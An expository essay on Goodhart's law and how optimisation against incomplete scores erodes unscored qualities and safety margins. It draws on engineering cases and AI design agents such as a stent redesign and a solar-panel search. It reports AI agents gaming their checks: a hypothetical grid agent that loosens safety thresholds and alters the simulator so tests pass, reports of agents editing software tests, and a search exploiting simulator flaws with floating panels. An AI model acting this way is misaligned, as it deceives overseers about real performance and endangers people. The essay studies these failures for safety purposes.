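- A resource constraint, C ≤ 0, determines which designs are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so any improvement uses some of a shared budget.
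- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

The developer scores designs by a fixed rule that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The search starts from an existing design and alters it step by step. In the model, the search can take any route, but it eventually gets as close as possible to the highest achievable score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the search settles on a final design, every unscored attribute of that design is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, and using that on a scored attribute would raise the score, so the search would not have finished.

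The proof depends on the assumption that lowering an unscored quality frees a resource that can raise the score. In this model, selection trades away an unscored quality when it uses a resource that a scored one could use instead. A quality that uses no such resource is left to chance, because lowering it doesn't raise the score.

### A generator with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content, but the same numbers work for the fusion generator. Suppose it has four attributes: power, low cost, fatigue life and resistance to misuse. None can fall below zero, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The true value is the total of all four, while the developer's score is power plus low cost. The first design has 3 points of each attribute, so its squares sum to 36, well below the limit.

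| Stage | Power and low cost, each | Fatigue life and misuse resistance, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Budget fully spent | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Unscored attributes partly drained | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the search can improve power and cost without reducing the other attributes, and the total rises. Once the budget runs out, each further gain requires giving up fatigue life or misuse resistance. Because the constraint uses squares, the exchange gets steadily worse. Giving up a little fatigue life initially adds about half as much power, but between the last two rows the score rises by 1 per cent while the total falls by 12 per cent. The score rises throughout, so the developer can't tell from it that the total has begun to fall.

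The best possible design has 5 points in every attribute and a total of 20, but the developer scores it at only 10. The table also assumes that the search uses the unused budget first. A search that took points from the unscored attributes earlier could do harm from the start and would still end with the same design.

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a floor can leave the developer better off than at the start. The generator's total ends at 14.1, below its peak but above its initial 12. If the first design had 4.5 points of each quality, the total would instead fall from 18 to 14.1. A mature design that already balances many qualities therefore has more to lose than a crude one.

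Neth proposes a condition that guarantees the final design will be worse than the starting one. Some unscored attribute must start above its floor, and every possible design with that attribute at its floor must be worse than the starting design. The generator with 4.5 points of everything meets this condition, because the best design with no resistance to misuse totals 17.3, but the generator with 3 points of everything does not.

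### When the loss has no limit

Another of Neth's examples shows the effect of lowering the floor on an unscored attribute. A design has two attributes, x and y, with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Its true value is x + y, but its score is x alone. If y cannot fall below zero, the search ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. If y could fall to −5, x would rise by only 0.07, to 4.32, and the total would fall to −0.68.

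Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalises this. It concerns the set of designs that fit the budget and have a true value of at least u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which roughly means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without the design either exceeding the budget or becoming worth less than u. Then, for any incomplete score and any u, optimisation eventually takes the true value below u, provided that the floor of some unscored attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails for some incomplete score.

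The proof starts with the highest-scoring design among those worth at least u, which exists by compactness. Lowering one of its unscored attributes a little further, and using what this frees to raise a scored one, gives a design with a higher score. The low floor leaves room for this reduction. A search that approaches the highest possible score must therefore eventually pass the first design's score, and every design that scores above the first is worth less than u.

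Compactness holds, for example, if the value of one more unit of each attribute, relative to how much of the budget it uses, falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and if a few technical conditions are met. Neth objects that it also rules out any measure of value that has a minimum, although optimisation can clearly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

It matters a great deal to engineers how far an unscored quality can fall before the test score drops. A generator with no fatigue life would break during its power test, so the test keeps fatigue life well above zero. Harm to people outside the machine can go much further before it lowers the score, because a generator delivers just as much power if someone can turn it into a warhead.

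### Paying people for what an employer can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, describes a similar problem in pay. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, tying pay strongly to the measured tasks draws effort away from the others if they compete for the worker's time and attention. For example, a teacher whose salary depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

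Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the employer should then weaken the bonus, and that a fixed wage can be best even if one task is easy to measure. If doing one task makes the other easier, the employer should instead strengthen the bonus, because it encourages both.

The case for a fixed wage assumes that people will do a reasonable job without a bonus. Many engineers will, out of professional pride or habit, but a random search needs a score to select a working generator over scrap. An AI model that has learned from human engineers can produce sensible designs before any reward training, so it falls somewhere between the two. For such a model, the nearest equivalent of a weak bonus is a short period of reward training, or a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

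### Four ways a score and a goal come apart

Competition for resources is only one reason a high score can mislead. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures now called Goodhart's law into four kinds.

The *regressional* effect comes from an imperfect match between score and goal. If a developer tests a thousand generators and picks the most powerful, the winner probably owes part of its lead to a meter that read slightly high. Its real power will fall short of the measurement, though it is still likely to be above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest of the four effects to correct, because statisticians can estimate how much of a lead is due to luck.

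In the *extremal* effect, score and goal are correlated among ordinary designs but not among extreme ones. All the generators built so far may have had walls thick enough to hold, but a hard search for more power thins the walls until they buckle. The generator with four attributes is another example, because its score and total value rise together only until the budget runs out. The effect is hard to predict from data on ordinary designs.

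A *causal* effect arises when the score and the goal share a cause but neither produces the other. Heavy generators may have lasted longer because careful manufacturers use more metal and also inspect their welds. Rewarding weight would then make generators heavier without improving their welds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, rewarding length can produce longer answers that are no more useful.

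The *adversarial* effect occurs only when someone manipulates the score, as Volkswagen's engineers did. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak to do this, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites more recent reports of AI agents that altered software tests to improve their results.

Selecting harder by test score can be useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that which one occurs depends on how often the gap between score and goal is very large. Suppose a test rig occasionally gives an ordinary generator a far higher reading than it should. The top scorer among a thousand generators will probably be a good one, because such an error is unlikely to occur in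 so few tests. The top scorer among a million will probably be an ordinary generator with a false reading, so testing more candidates makes the choice worse.

### How close a score must be to the goal

These examples don't show whether a nearly correct score would be safe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, using a model in which training guarantees that an AI system's goal closely matches what people want. The system then optimises the world for its own goal with unlimited power. They call a goal catastrophic if optimising for it always reduces human value to its lowest level, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

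They first consider a world with a finite number of states, in which training limits the share of states that the system values differently from people. If people regard no state as perfect, a single error can be catastrophic. In their example, a system controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic goal must be wrong about all of them and at least one other state, assuming that people assign at least three different values overall.

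The second case is a bounded world that varies continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Training makes large disagreements as rare as the developer likes among randomly sampled states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic goal can still pass. They take the human goal and add a very narrow spike at the worst state, so that the system ranks that state highest. Random sampling will almost never land on the spike, but an unlimited search will find it. A held-out test has the same weakness, because it measures how often a score is wrong on typical designs, while a hard search looks for the rare designs on which it is wrong.

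In the third case, the score includes every attribute people care about but may weigh them wrongly. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible designs is bounded, some score of this kind will lead to the worst of the designs in which improving any attribute means reducing another. For the generator, that design has 10 points of power and nothing else, so its total is 10, below the 12 the generator started with.

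In this example, getting one weight wrong by a factor of two lowers the total far less than leaving two attributes out. If the developer counts power double, the search ends with a total of 18.9 out of a possible 20. If power counts ten times as much as each of the others, the total is 12.8.

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic goals exist but don't address how likely training is to produce one. They concede that the narrow spike is not very natural. Their informal summary, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, also describes a stricter condition that would exclude the worst cases. If every design's score were within a small amount ε of its true value, the highest-scoring design would have a true value within 2ε of the best. They doubt anyone could guarantee this, because one small error anywhere would violate the condition.

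### How much a developer would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues study objectives that judge only outcomes, and ask how much information a developer must put into such a score to make it safe. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns points for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise its score, and together they create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

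In Marklund and colleagues' mathematical model, the developer fixes the score before the system learns how the world works, and the system then finds the plan with the highest expected score. An outcome counts as catastrophic if the average true value falls below a threshold, V†, which lies between two baselines. The upper baseline is the value of acting without any knowledge of the world or the developer's wishes. A robot with an untrained controller, for instance, falls over and does no harm. The lower baseline, V̄, is the value of perfectly pursuing an arbitrary goal. The researchers expect it to be much lower, because a highly capable system might rearrange the world in ways that suit nobody.

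They prove that a safe score must contain at least this many bits of information about what the developer wants:

(1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2), where D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Here σ̄ is the spread of true values when the system pursues the arbitrary goal. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable system could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. D roughly reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. Most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the developer has to identify about 1/p safe ones to be reasonably sure that the system can achieve at least one.

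Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the developer might need millions or billions of them. But with p at one in a million, V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.01, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, far less than the data developers use to train a language model. The theorem supports the alarming conclusion only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or hard to attain.

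The proof also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the rest, so learning that one generator poisons its neighbours would reveal nothing about a nearly identical generator. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same value, but they still treat the groups as independent of each other. Real knowledge applies much more widely than that. A rule against poisoning people, for instance, covers every kind of generator and most other machines.

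Their last theorem is more hopeful. Even if a score can contain very little information, there is some score and some limited amount of optimisation that will do better than acting without any knowledge, as long as some of the plans that look equally good at the outset are really better than others. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's case for weak bonuses, since a score that is useful under light pressure can be disastrous under heavy pressure. The theorem does not show a developer how to find the right amount of optimisation.

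### When the argument weakens

All these proofs assume strong optimisation of a fixed score, and most also assume real trade-offs. Many engineering projects lack at least one of these.

Sometimes an unscored quality helps a scored one. Suppose a generator with a longer fatigue life also delivers more power, so that each point of fatigue life adds half a point to the score. The search then ends with 6.7 points each for power and low cost, 3.3 for fatigue life and none for misuse resistance. Fatigue life finishes above its starting level of 3, even though it isn't scored directly. The four qualities total 16.7 points, compared with 14.1 when fatigue life adds nothing to the score.

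A search may also stop early. Suppose the candidates' scores and some unscored quality both follow bell curves. On average, the best of a thousand candidates scores 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million scores 4.9 above. If the correlation between the score and the unscored quality is −0.3, the winner's unscored quality is on average about 1.0 standard deviation below the mean with a thousand candidates and 1.5 below with a million. A thousandfold increase in candidates therefore increases the loss by only about half. If the correlation is zero, the winner's unscored quality is on average at the mean in both cases, as the neglect hypothesis predicts. Reinforcement learning can go further than picking the best candidate, because each round of training shifts the average of the next designs.

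Developers can also set limits or revise the score. If they could measure fatigue life and misuse resistance and required at least 3 points of each, the search would stop at a total of 18.8, with both qualities exactly at the minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly changing which attributes the score includes, while holding the excluded ones constant, can lead to the best design. Neth replies that this requires the developer to measure every attribute and know how much each matters, and that a developer who could do so would have little need for an incomplete score.

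Neth prefers the simpler rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better score. This requires only a sense of whether the true value is rising or falling, but the evidence can come late. For example, drivers saw no sign of trouble with Takata's inflators for about seven years.

Finally, an AI model that has learned from human engineering does not start from a random design. It may thicken walls or add shut-off valves because engineers usually do, even if no test rewards this. Reward training changes how often the model does such things. A simple formula for the result is

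new probability of a design ∝ old probability × exp(λ × score),

where λ is the strength of the optimisation. Cross and colleagues use this formula as an example of an optimiser, and Marklund and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour leads to a formula of the same form.

Suppose the model initially designs 99 per cent of its generators with thick walls, and a thin wall adds one point to the score. The share of designs with thin walls rises to about 7 per cent at λ = 2, 60 per cent at λ = 5 and 99.6 per cent at λ = 10. If thin walls add nothing to the score, the share stays at 1 per cent however strong the optimisation. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, but a developer can find out which case applies by counting the thick walls in the model's designs at several points during training.

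## How optimisation uses up safety margins

A design scores no better for exceeding what a limit requires, and the extra margin usually adds expense or reduces performance. A search for a cheaper or more powerful generator will therefore thin the walls until they barely meet the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on unscored attributes predicts this, with the limit setting how thin the walls can get.

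Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, optimised a pair of telecommunications satellites that share a rocket. They wanted the first satellite to hold its position for as many years as possible before its propellant ran out. The limits included how long each satellite could take to climb to its final orbit and how much propellant it could carry. The best design lasted 20.43 years and was almost exactly at the limits for the first satellite's climbing time and propellant. Once the researchers allowed for ordinary variation in factors such as thruster efficiency, the design had about a 50 per cent chance of breaking each of those two limits. It had almost no chance of breaking the others because it was not close to them.

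### Why a test barely registers lost margin

Engineers compare margin with scatter using the *reliability index*:

β = (average strength − average load) / √(strength spread² + load spread²).

Spread here means standard deviation. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, β determines the probability that the load exceeds the strength.

Suppose the brackets that hold the generator's magnets have an average strength of 100 with a spread of 8, and the load on them averages 70 with a spread of 6. The average margin is 30 and the combined spread is 10, so β is 3 and about 0.1 per cent of brackets fail. The table shows what happens as an optimiser trims the brackets. The last two columns give the chance that a single prototype survives a test at the average load and at a load of 88, three standard deviations above average.

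| Average strength | β | Failures in use | Passes at load 70 | Passes at load 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.13% | 99.99% | 93% |
| 90 | 2 | 2.3% | 99.4% | 60% |
| 85 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 97% | 35% |
| 80 | 1 | 16% | 89% | 16% |

Trimming the average strength from 100 to 85 makes failures in use 50 times as common, but a prototype tested at the average load still passes 97 per cent of the time. Even if the developer tests ten prototypes, there is a 73 per cent chance that all pass. Testing at a load of 88 separates the designs much better, but it sometimes fails a good one.

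More tests at the average load would not make an optimiser keep the margin, because its score would still count only failures at that load. If a pass earns 100 points and each unit of strength deducts half a point, brackets with a strength of about 87 get the highest average score, but around 4 per cent of them would fail in use.

### Structures tuned to buckle in several ways at once

The margin left after optimisation can also depend on how closely the finished structure matches the design. A thin part under compression can buckle, or suddenly bend sideways, at a load far below the one that would crush it. A hollow column can buckle in two ways: the whole column bows, or its thin walls wrinkle while the column stays straight. Extra resistance to one is wasted if the other happens first, so designers traditionally chose dimensions at which both would happen at the same load.

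Bushnell (1981) reports in *Buckling of Shells* that Koiter and Skaloud warned in 1962 that designs that buckle in two ways at the same load might be especially sensitive to small imperfections. Van der Neut then confirmed this for a simple column made of two flat strips, or flanges, held a fixed distance apart. The column needs the flanges' stiffness to stay straight, but a wrinkled flange keeps only about 41 per cent of its stiffness against further compression. Perfectly flat flanges keep all of it until they reach the wrinkling load. Real flanges are slightly wavy, and the waves grow as the load rises, so they soften earlier. A column with plenty of spare resistance to bowing can tolerate this softening. Van der Neut found that imperfections most weakened columns designed to bow and wrinkle at the same load, which have no spare resistance.

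Thompson and Lewis then looked for the strongest column of a given weight when the flanges are wavy. The strength of the best design fell steeply as the waves grew. For small waves, the best column would bow at a slightly lower load than it would wrinkle. In the 1970s Thompson and his colleague Giles Hunt generalised the warning about optimised structures.

*Postcritical Imperfection-Sensitive Buckling and Optimal Bracing of Large Regular Frames* (Bažant and Xiang, 1997) gives an example in which a safety margin lost to optimisation would cost little to restore. A tall building frame with weak bracing buckles by swaying, and one with strong bracing buckles without swaying. At a critical bracing stiffness, both kinds of buckling occur at the same load. Stiffer bracing would not raise the load at which a perfect frame buckles, so an optimiser that considers only this load would not add any.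 But the frame is most sensitive to imperfections at the critical stiffness, and stiffer bracing removes that sensitivity entirely. Bažant and Xiang recommend bracing with perhaps 1.1 to 2 times the critical stiffness.

More accurate construction is a poor substitute for stronger bracing. In frames with critical or weaker bracing, the loss of strength grows with the two-thirds power of the imperfection's size (Koiter's law), so making the frame 1,000 times more accurate would reduce the loss only 100-fold.

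Errors in the calculation use up margin in the same way. In one of Bushnell's examples, an optimiser used simple formulas to find the lightest cylinder with internal stiffening rings that would withstand an outside pressure of 12.55 megapascals. According to those formulas, this design was on the point of buckling in four ways at that pressure. A more accurate calculation showed that even a perfect cylinder would buckle at 11.35 megapascals, about 10 per cent below the required pressure. The simple formulas treated the parts separately, although the rings and the wall deform together.

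Later work has shown that structures with coinciding buckling loads are not always fragile, but the coincidence is a reason to check their sensitivity to imperfections. Bushnell reports that Crawford and Hedgepeth studied lattice columns and sandwich panels and found little penalty for making the buckling loads coincide, though designers still had to leave a margin for imperfections. Ohsaki (2003), in *Sensitivity analysis of an optimized bar-spring model with hill-top branching*, found that optimising a simple model often made several kinds of instability coincide, but the resulting structure was not sensitive to imperfections. Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, describe an optimised dome that was less sensitive than an unoptimised one.

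That check can be difficult for thin cylinders. *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (2026) describes calculations for a cylinder with one local defect, and two numbers define the defect's shape. A small change in either number can change which kind of instability starts the collapse, which makes the buckling load jump. The load does not always fall steadily as the defect grows, so a manufacturer cannot guarantee a cylinder's strength just by limiting the size of its dents.

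### Highly optimized tolerance

Carlson and Doyle's 1999 theory paper, *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, extends the argument from structures to optimised systems in general. In its model, a forester plants trees on a square grid. A spark then lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The forester can leave gaps as firebreaks, but each gap means fewer trees. A layout's score is the average share of the grid that still has trees after one spark.

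Sparks are more common in some places than others, so the best forests have many small patches where sparks are likely and a few large ones where they are rare. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, a procedure that added trees one at a time, always in the best remaining place, reached scores above 0.9. Random planting does much worse, because beyond a certain density most trees join into one huge patch.

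But the high-scoring forest is fragile in ways its score does not show. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire cross into the next patch. The large patches are where sparks used to be rare, so they burn if sparks start landing there. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) derive a formula for a similar forest, under which a place where sparks are 1,000 times rarer should have a patch 100 times as large. Carlson and Doyle use the term *highly optimized tolerance* for systems like this, which withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes. They suggest that computer networks, power grids and living things behave similarly, and cite the Ariane 5 crash as an example.

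They also stress that the model forest doesn't realistically represent any particular system, and its predictions do not match real fires. In Newman and colleagues' version, fires at least ten times as large are about 32 times as rare, compared with only about three times as rare in real forests.

Newman and colleagues' main criticism is that the worst fires come from scoring designs by average yield, which treats one fire that destroys everything as no worse than 100 fires that each destroy 1 per cent. When they penalised large fires more heavily, fires that destroyed the whole forest disappeared. The average yield on a 128 by 128 grid fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger penalty. They expected the smaller patches in these designs to also limit the damage from faulty firebreaks and unexpected sparks, but did not test this. They note that the penalty could reduce yield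 more in other models.

Their result is encouraging for a developer who can say which losses would be intolerable, but it doesn't prove that robustness always requires little loss of performance. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied networks whose parts respond in proportion to their inputs. They found that large ones could not both perform as well as possible and tolerate changes in their connections.

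### The optimizer's curse

Picking the design with the best test result can also make the remaining margin look larger than it is. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good designs, and each result contains a random error with a spread of 1. The highest result will be too high by 1.5 on average, because the developer has picked the luckiest design. The average overestimate rises to 2.5 with 100 designs and 3.2 with 1,000. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It is closely related to the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

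The curse does not require the designs to be equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Compare the design with the highest measurement, the winner, with the design that is truly best. The winner's measurement is at least as high as the best design's, and its true value is no higher. Therefore

winner's measurement − winner's true value ≥ best design's measurement − best design's true value.

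If the tests are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average, because luck in the tests has no effect on which design is truly best. The left-hand side must then average zero or more.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 bracket designs, all with an average strength of 85, and the developer measures each average with an error that has a standard deviation of 3. The design with the highest measurement will appear to have an average strength of about 95. Engineers who used that figure would predict that 0.7 per cent of brackets would fail, a tenth of the true rate.

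The optimizer's curse weakens when the designs differ in true value, because luck has less influence on which one wins. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three designs tested with an error that has a standard deviation of 1. The winner's test result overstates its true value by an average of 0.85 if the designs are equal, 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart, and 0.21 if they are 2 apart. The original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation, so the curse weakens more slowly than it reported.

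Smith and Winkler recommend combining each measurement with a prior estimate of how good such designs usually are. If true quality varies as much between designs as the test error does, engineers should halve each design's measured lead over the average. The design that tests best out of 1,000 would then appear to lead by about 4.6 units but really lead by about 2.3. It would still be the best choice, but with less margin than it appeared to have. Ben-Haim objects that engineers may have no sound basis for the prior estimate. They can avoid this problem by running new tests on the winning design, as they can for rare failures.

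### Safety factors and design codes

The oldest protection is a safety factor, which requires a design to bear some multiple of the expected load. Design codes, the rules that engineers in a field must follow, often specify one. A factor derived from experience can cover causes of failure that nobody has identified. For thin cylinders, engineers multiply the theoretical buckling load by a reduction factor taken from old test results. Bushnell describes one such method, which its developers checked against more than 250 tested cylinders. They recommended a factor low enough that 99 per cent of cylinders should bear more than the reduced load. Engineers can use the method without knowing which dent or uneven support weakened each cylinder.

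If a design code sets a minimum safety factor, an optimiser cannot go below it, but it can remove any margin that engineers used to add on top. Suppose the code requires brackets with an average strength of 85, but engineers round up to the next standard size and their brackets average 100. About one bracket in 740 fails, and the code looks safe partly because the brackets exceed its requirement. If an optimiser designed brackets to meet the code exactly, one in 15 would fail.

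A single safety factor also ignores how much strength varies. The original brackets are on average 1.43 times as strong as the average load requires, and 0.1 per cent of them fail. With the same factor but a more variable material, with a strength spread of 20, 7.5 per cent would fail. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) warns that safety factors usually make designs too cautious, but can make them unreliable if engineers choose the wrong value.

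### Putting the scatter into the score

In reliability-based optimisation, engineers describe how strength, load and other quantities vary, and require the probability of breaking each limit to stay below a chosen value, so the optimiser has to keep enough margin for that variation. Sapin and colleagues compared this method with fixed margins of one, two or three standard deviations on the two limits their first design had reached.

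| Method | Years in position | Chance of breaking the climbing-time limit | Chance of breaking the propellant limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 20.43 | 50.45% | 50.30% |
| One standard deviation | 20.08 | 17.70% | 16.39% |
| Two standard deviations | 19.74 | 1.46% | 1.89% |
| Three standard deviations | 19.41 | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Reliability-based | 20.09 | 0.00% | 0.26% |

The reliability-based design lost about four months of service compared with the design that had no margin, while the design with three-standard-deviation margins lost a year. The three-standard-deviation design was also somewhat safer, so this comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the reliability-based method. But the reliability-based design lasted longer than the one with two-standard-deviation margins, and both risks were lower. Each step of its optimisation took about 100 times as long.

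The accuracy of the probabilities depends on how accurately the scatter is described. Engineers often estimate the scatter from a few samples. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) shows that designs based directly on such estimates meet the reliability target only on average, so some fall short. The paper proposes an extra margin that shrinks as engineers collect more data.

In robust optimisation, engineers look for designs that keep working well when conditions or dimensions vary. For example, they can score a design by its average performance minus a penalty for variation, or by its worst performance within a given range of conditions or dimensions. Ohsaki and Ikeda describe methods that search for the most damaging imperfection of a given size and then optimise the structure with that imperfection in it. This deals directly with the fragility van der Neut found, as long as the engineers have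 included the right kinds of imperfection.

Neither method protects against hazards missing from the description. Sapin and colleagues included nine sources of variation for each satellite, all following bell curves, such as errors in weighing the satellite and in measuring its remaining propellant. They did not include a leaking valve. The three-standard-deviation margins would leave more propellant to make up for a leak, but would shorten service by about eight months compared with the reliability-based design. The optimisation cannot be used to judge whether the extra propellant is worth the lost service, because it assigns no probability to a leak.

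## Checking AI-made physical designs against tests they were not optimised for

AI systems now do the kind of optimisation that uses up safety margins, usually testing designs in simulation. To check the result, engineers can freeze the design when the search ends, then run it and the design it would replace in a held-out test that reproduces more of real use. In that test, they measure the original score again, along with quantities it left out. If they change the design in response, the held-out test has become part of the search, and they need a new one to check the revised design.

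### A stent redesigned in 15 simulations

Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) come closest to this procedure in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*. They worked on a stent, a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Doctors crimp, or squeeze, a stent onto a balloon, push it to the narrowing and inflate the balloon. This stent consists of zigzag rings with 60 bends, or crowns, where most of the stretching happens. It is made of magnesium, which dissolves in the body over time but tolerates less stretching than the alloys in permanent stents.

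The language model GPT-6 Astra could run 15 simulations, including one of the original design. It could set about 1,650 values in the stent's computer model, and ordinary software then built and simulated each version. The score was the 90th percentile of the strain (the metal's permanent deformation) in the 60 crowns. The main limits were that the stent had to expand to about the same inner width as the original, shorten by about the same amount or less, and use no more metal.

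In its main run, the AI agent cut the score by 32 per cent for $19 in model fees. Strain in the six crowns above the 90th percentile did not affect the score, so the agent might have moved strain into them. The researchers checked the worst crown and found that its strain had also fallen by 32 per cent.

The researchers set the limit on inner diameter 0.01 millimetres below the original design's diameter to allow for noise in the simulation. The agent's design used up about 0.007 millimetres of that allowance, ending 0.003 millimetres above the limit. That remaining margin is smaller than the 0.005 millimetres by which the diameter varied when the researchers rebuilt nearly identical designs. Such a small difference in diameter is unlikely to matter to a patient, but it shows that an optimiser will use up a tolerance meant for measurement error. The agent's final report included a warning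 that its results "are not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation".

### An earlier design in a fuller simulation

Each simulation in the search took only about two hours because it left out crimping and damage. One of the agent's earlier designs scored 25 per cent better than the original. Dirk Steglich, who is not an author of the study, ran this design through a fuller model he had built with a colleague. The fuller model takes 17 to 39 hours to run, simulates both crimping and expansion, and tracks tiny voids that grow in the metal as it deforms. The metal starts to fail when voids fill 0.3 per cent of its volume, because they then begin to merge.

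| Quantity in the fuller model | Original | Agent's design |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of crown strain | | 14% lower |
| Strain in the worst crown | | 24% lower |
| Voids at the worst spot, fully expanded | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Stent diameter when the worst spot starts to fail | 15.2 mm | 16.1 mm |
| Share of metal past the failure threshold | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Force needed for crimping | | about 16% higher |

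Just over half of the improvement in the score remained in the fuller model. Rebuilding a design changes its score by at most about 2.5 per cent, which is too little to explain the loss. But the fuller model also used a different magnesium alloy, so one comparison cannot separate the effect of the alloy from the effect of simulating crimping.

The worst spot carried 63 per cent less damage, a bigger improvement than the score had predicted. The agent did this by spreading the bending over more of the metal, which also pushed more of it past the failure threshold. Crimping became harder, and crown tips on neighbouring rings touched when the stent was fully crimped. The agent had added metal to the outer edges of those tips, which probably narrowed the gap between them. A design rule kept facing tips at least half a millimetre apart, but it applied only to the stent before crimping.

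Both stents began to fail long before they reached their full diameter of about 23 millimetres, so the check shows that the new design is better than the original in this alloy, but not that either is sound. It also provides little evidence about the earlier design that scored 32 per cent better, which nobody ran in the fuller model. That design has much thinner struts than the original, whereas the new one keeps the original strut width and lengthens the straight sections between crowns by a fifth.

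Neither simulation includes the surrounding artery, the flexing caused by the heartbeat or the gradual dissolving of the stent. If corrosion removes the same depth of metal from both stents, the thinner struts of the earlier design will have less metal left. The limit on metal does not prevent this, because it applies only to the total amount.

### When the simulation itself is wrong

An agent that makes good use of test results will also follow errors in them. Starostina and colleagues shuffled the strain figures between crowns and replayed part of the main run. The agent then made 18 predictions of which crowns would be most strained in its next designs. Fourteen named one of the five worst crowns in the shuffled figures, and only one named a crown among the five worst in the true figures.

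Engineering knowledge gave some protection against a faulty simulation. The simulation fixes three points on the stent to stop it from drifting, which artificially strains the crowns nearby. When the researchers removed every hint that the part was a stent, GPT-6 Astra moved a link away from one of those crowns. This avoided the artificial strain without improving the design, and the stent shortened by 66 per cent more. With the hints left in, the model proposed a real improvement. However, two of the three answers it gave with the hints also made the stent longer, which reduces the percentage shortening without any real benefit. The researchers therefore set the limit on shortening in millimetres. The evidence for this protection is weak, because they ran the original prompt only twice and each altered version once.

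Conventional software can go wrong in the same way. The researchers also ran Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes a part's surface to reduce stress. The stress it was targeting fell by 39 per cent, but strain built up in neighbouring patches it was not allowed to move. In one place, the strain reached 2.7 times the highest value in the material data. The simulation holds stress constant beyond that value, so the excess strain could not show up in the stress Tosca was targeting. Tosca's best valid design improved the agent's score by 10 per cent, and its later designs were worse. The researchers think an expert might well get better results from Tosca with a different set-up.

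### Solar panels that floated

In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for ways to stack solar panels on a flat roof so that they catch more light in the morning and evening. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates the arrangement. The score was the energy the panels would collect in Boston on 21 June. At six-minute intervals through that day, a simulator traced a ray from each small area of panel towards the sun and counted the area as shaded if the ray hit another panel.

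The first search found arrangements that collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel. They did so by leaving panels unsupported in mid-air so that light could pass underneath. Google's coding agent Antigravity identified the fault and wrote a check. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground, follows shared corners from panel to panel, and penalises any design with panels it cannot reach.

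The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps between stacked panels were so small that the ray tracer missed some surfaces, and several panels could collect the same light. The researchers added a penalty for overlap. They also had to keep the panels inside the permitted space, because the search had moved some outside it, out of the shade.

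After each search, Antigravity and a human expert looked for designs that broke the laws of physics, patched the simulator or the score, and searched again. With the patches in place, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel and 2.9 per cent more than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area. Another design collected 89 per cent of the cube's energy with 40 per cent less panel area.

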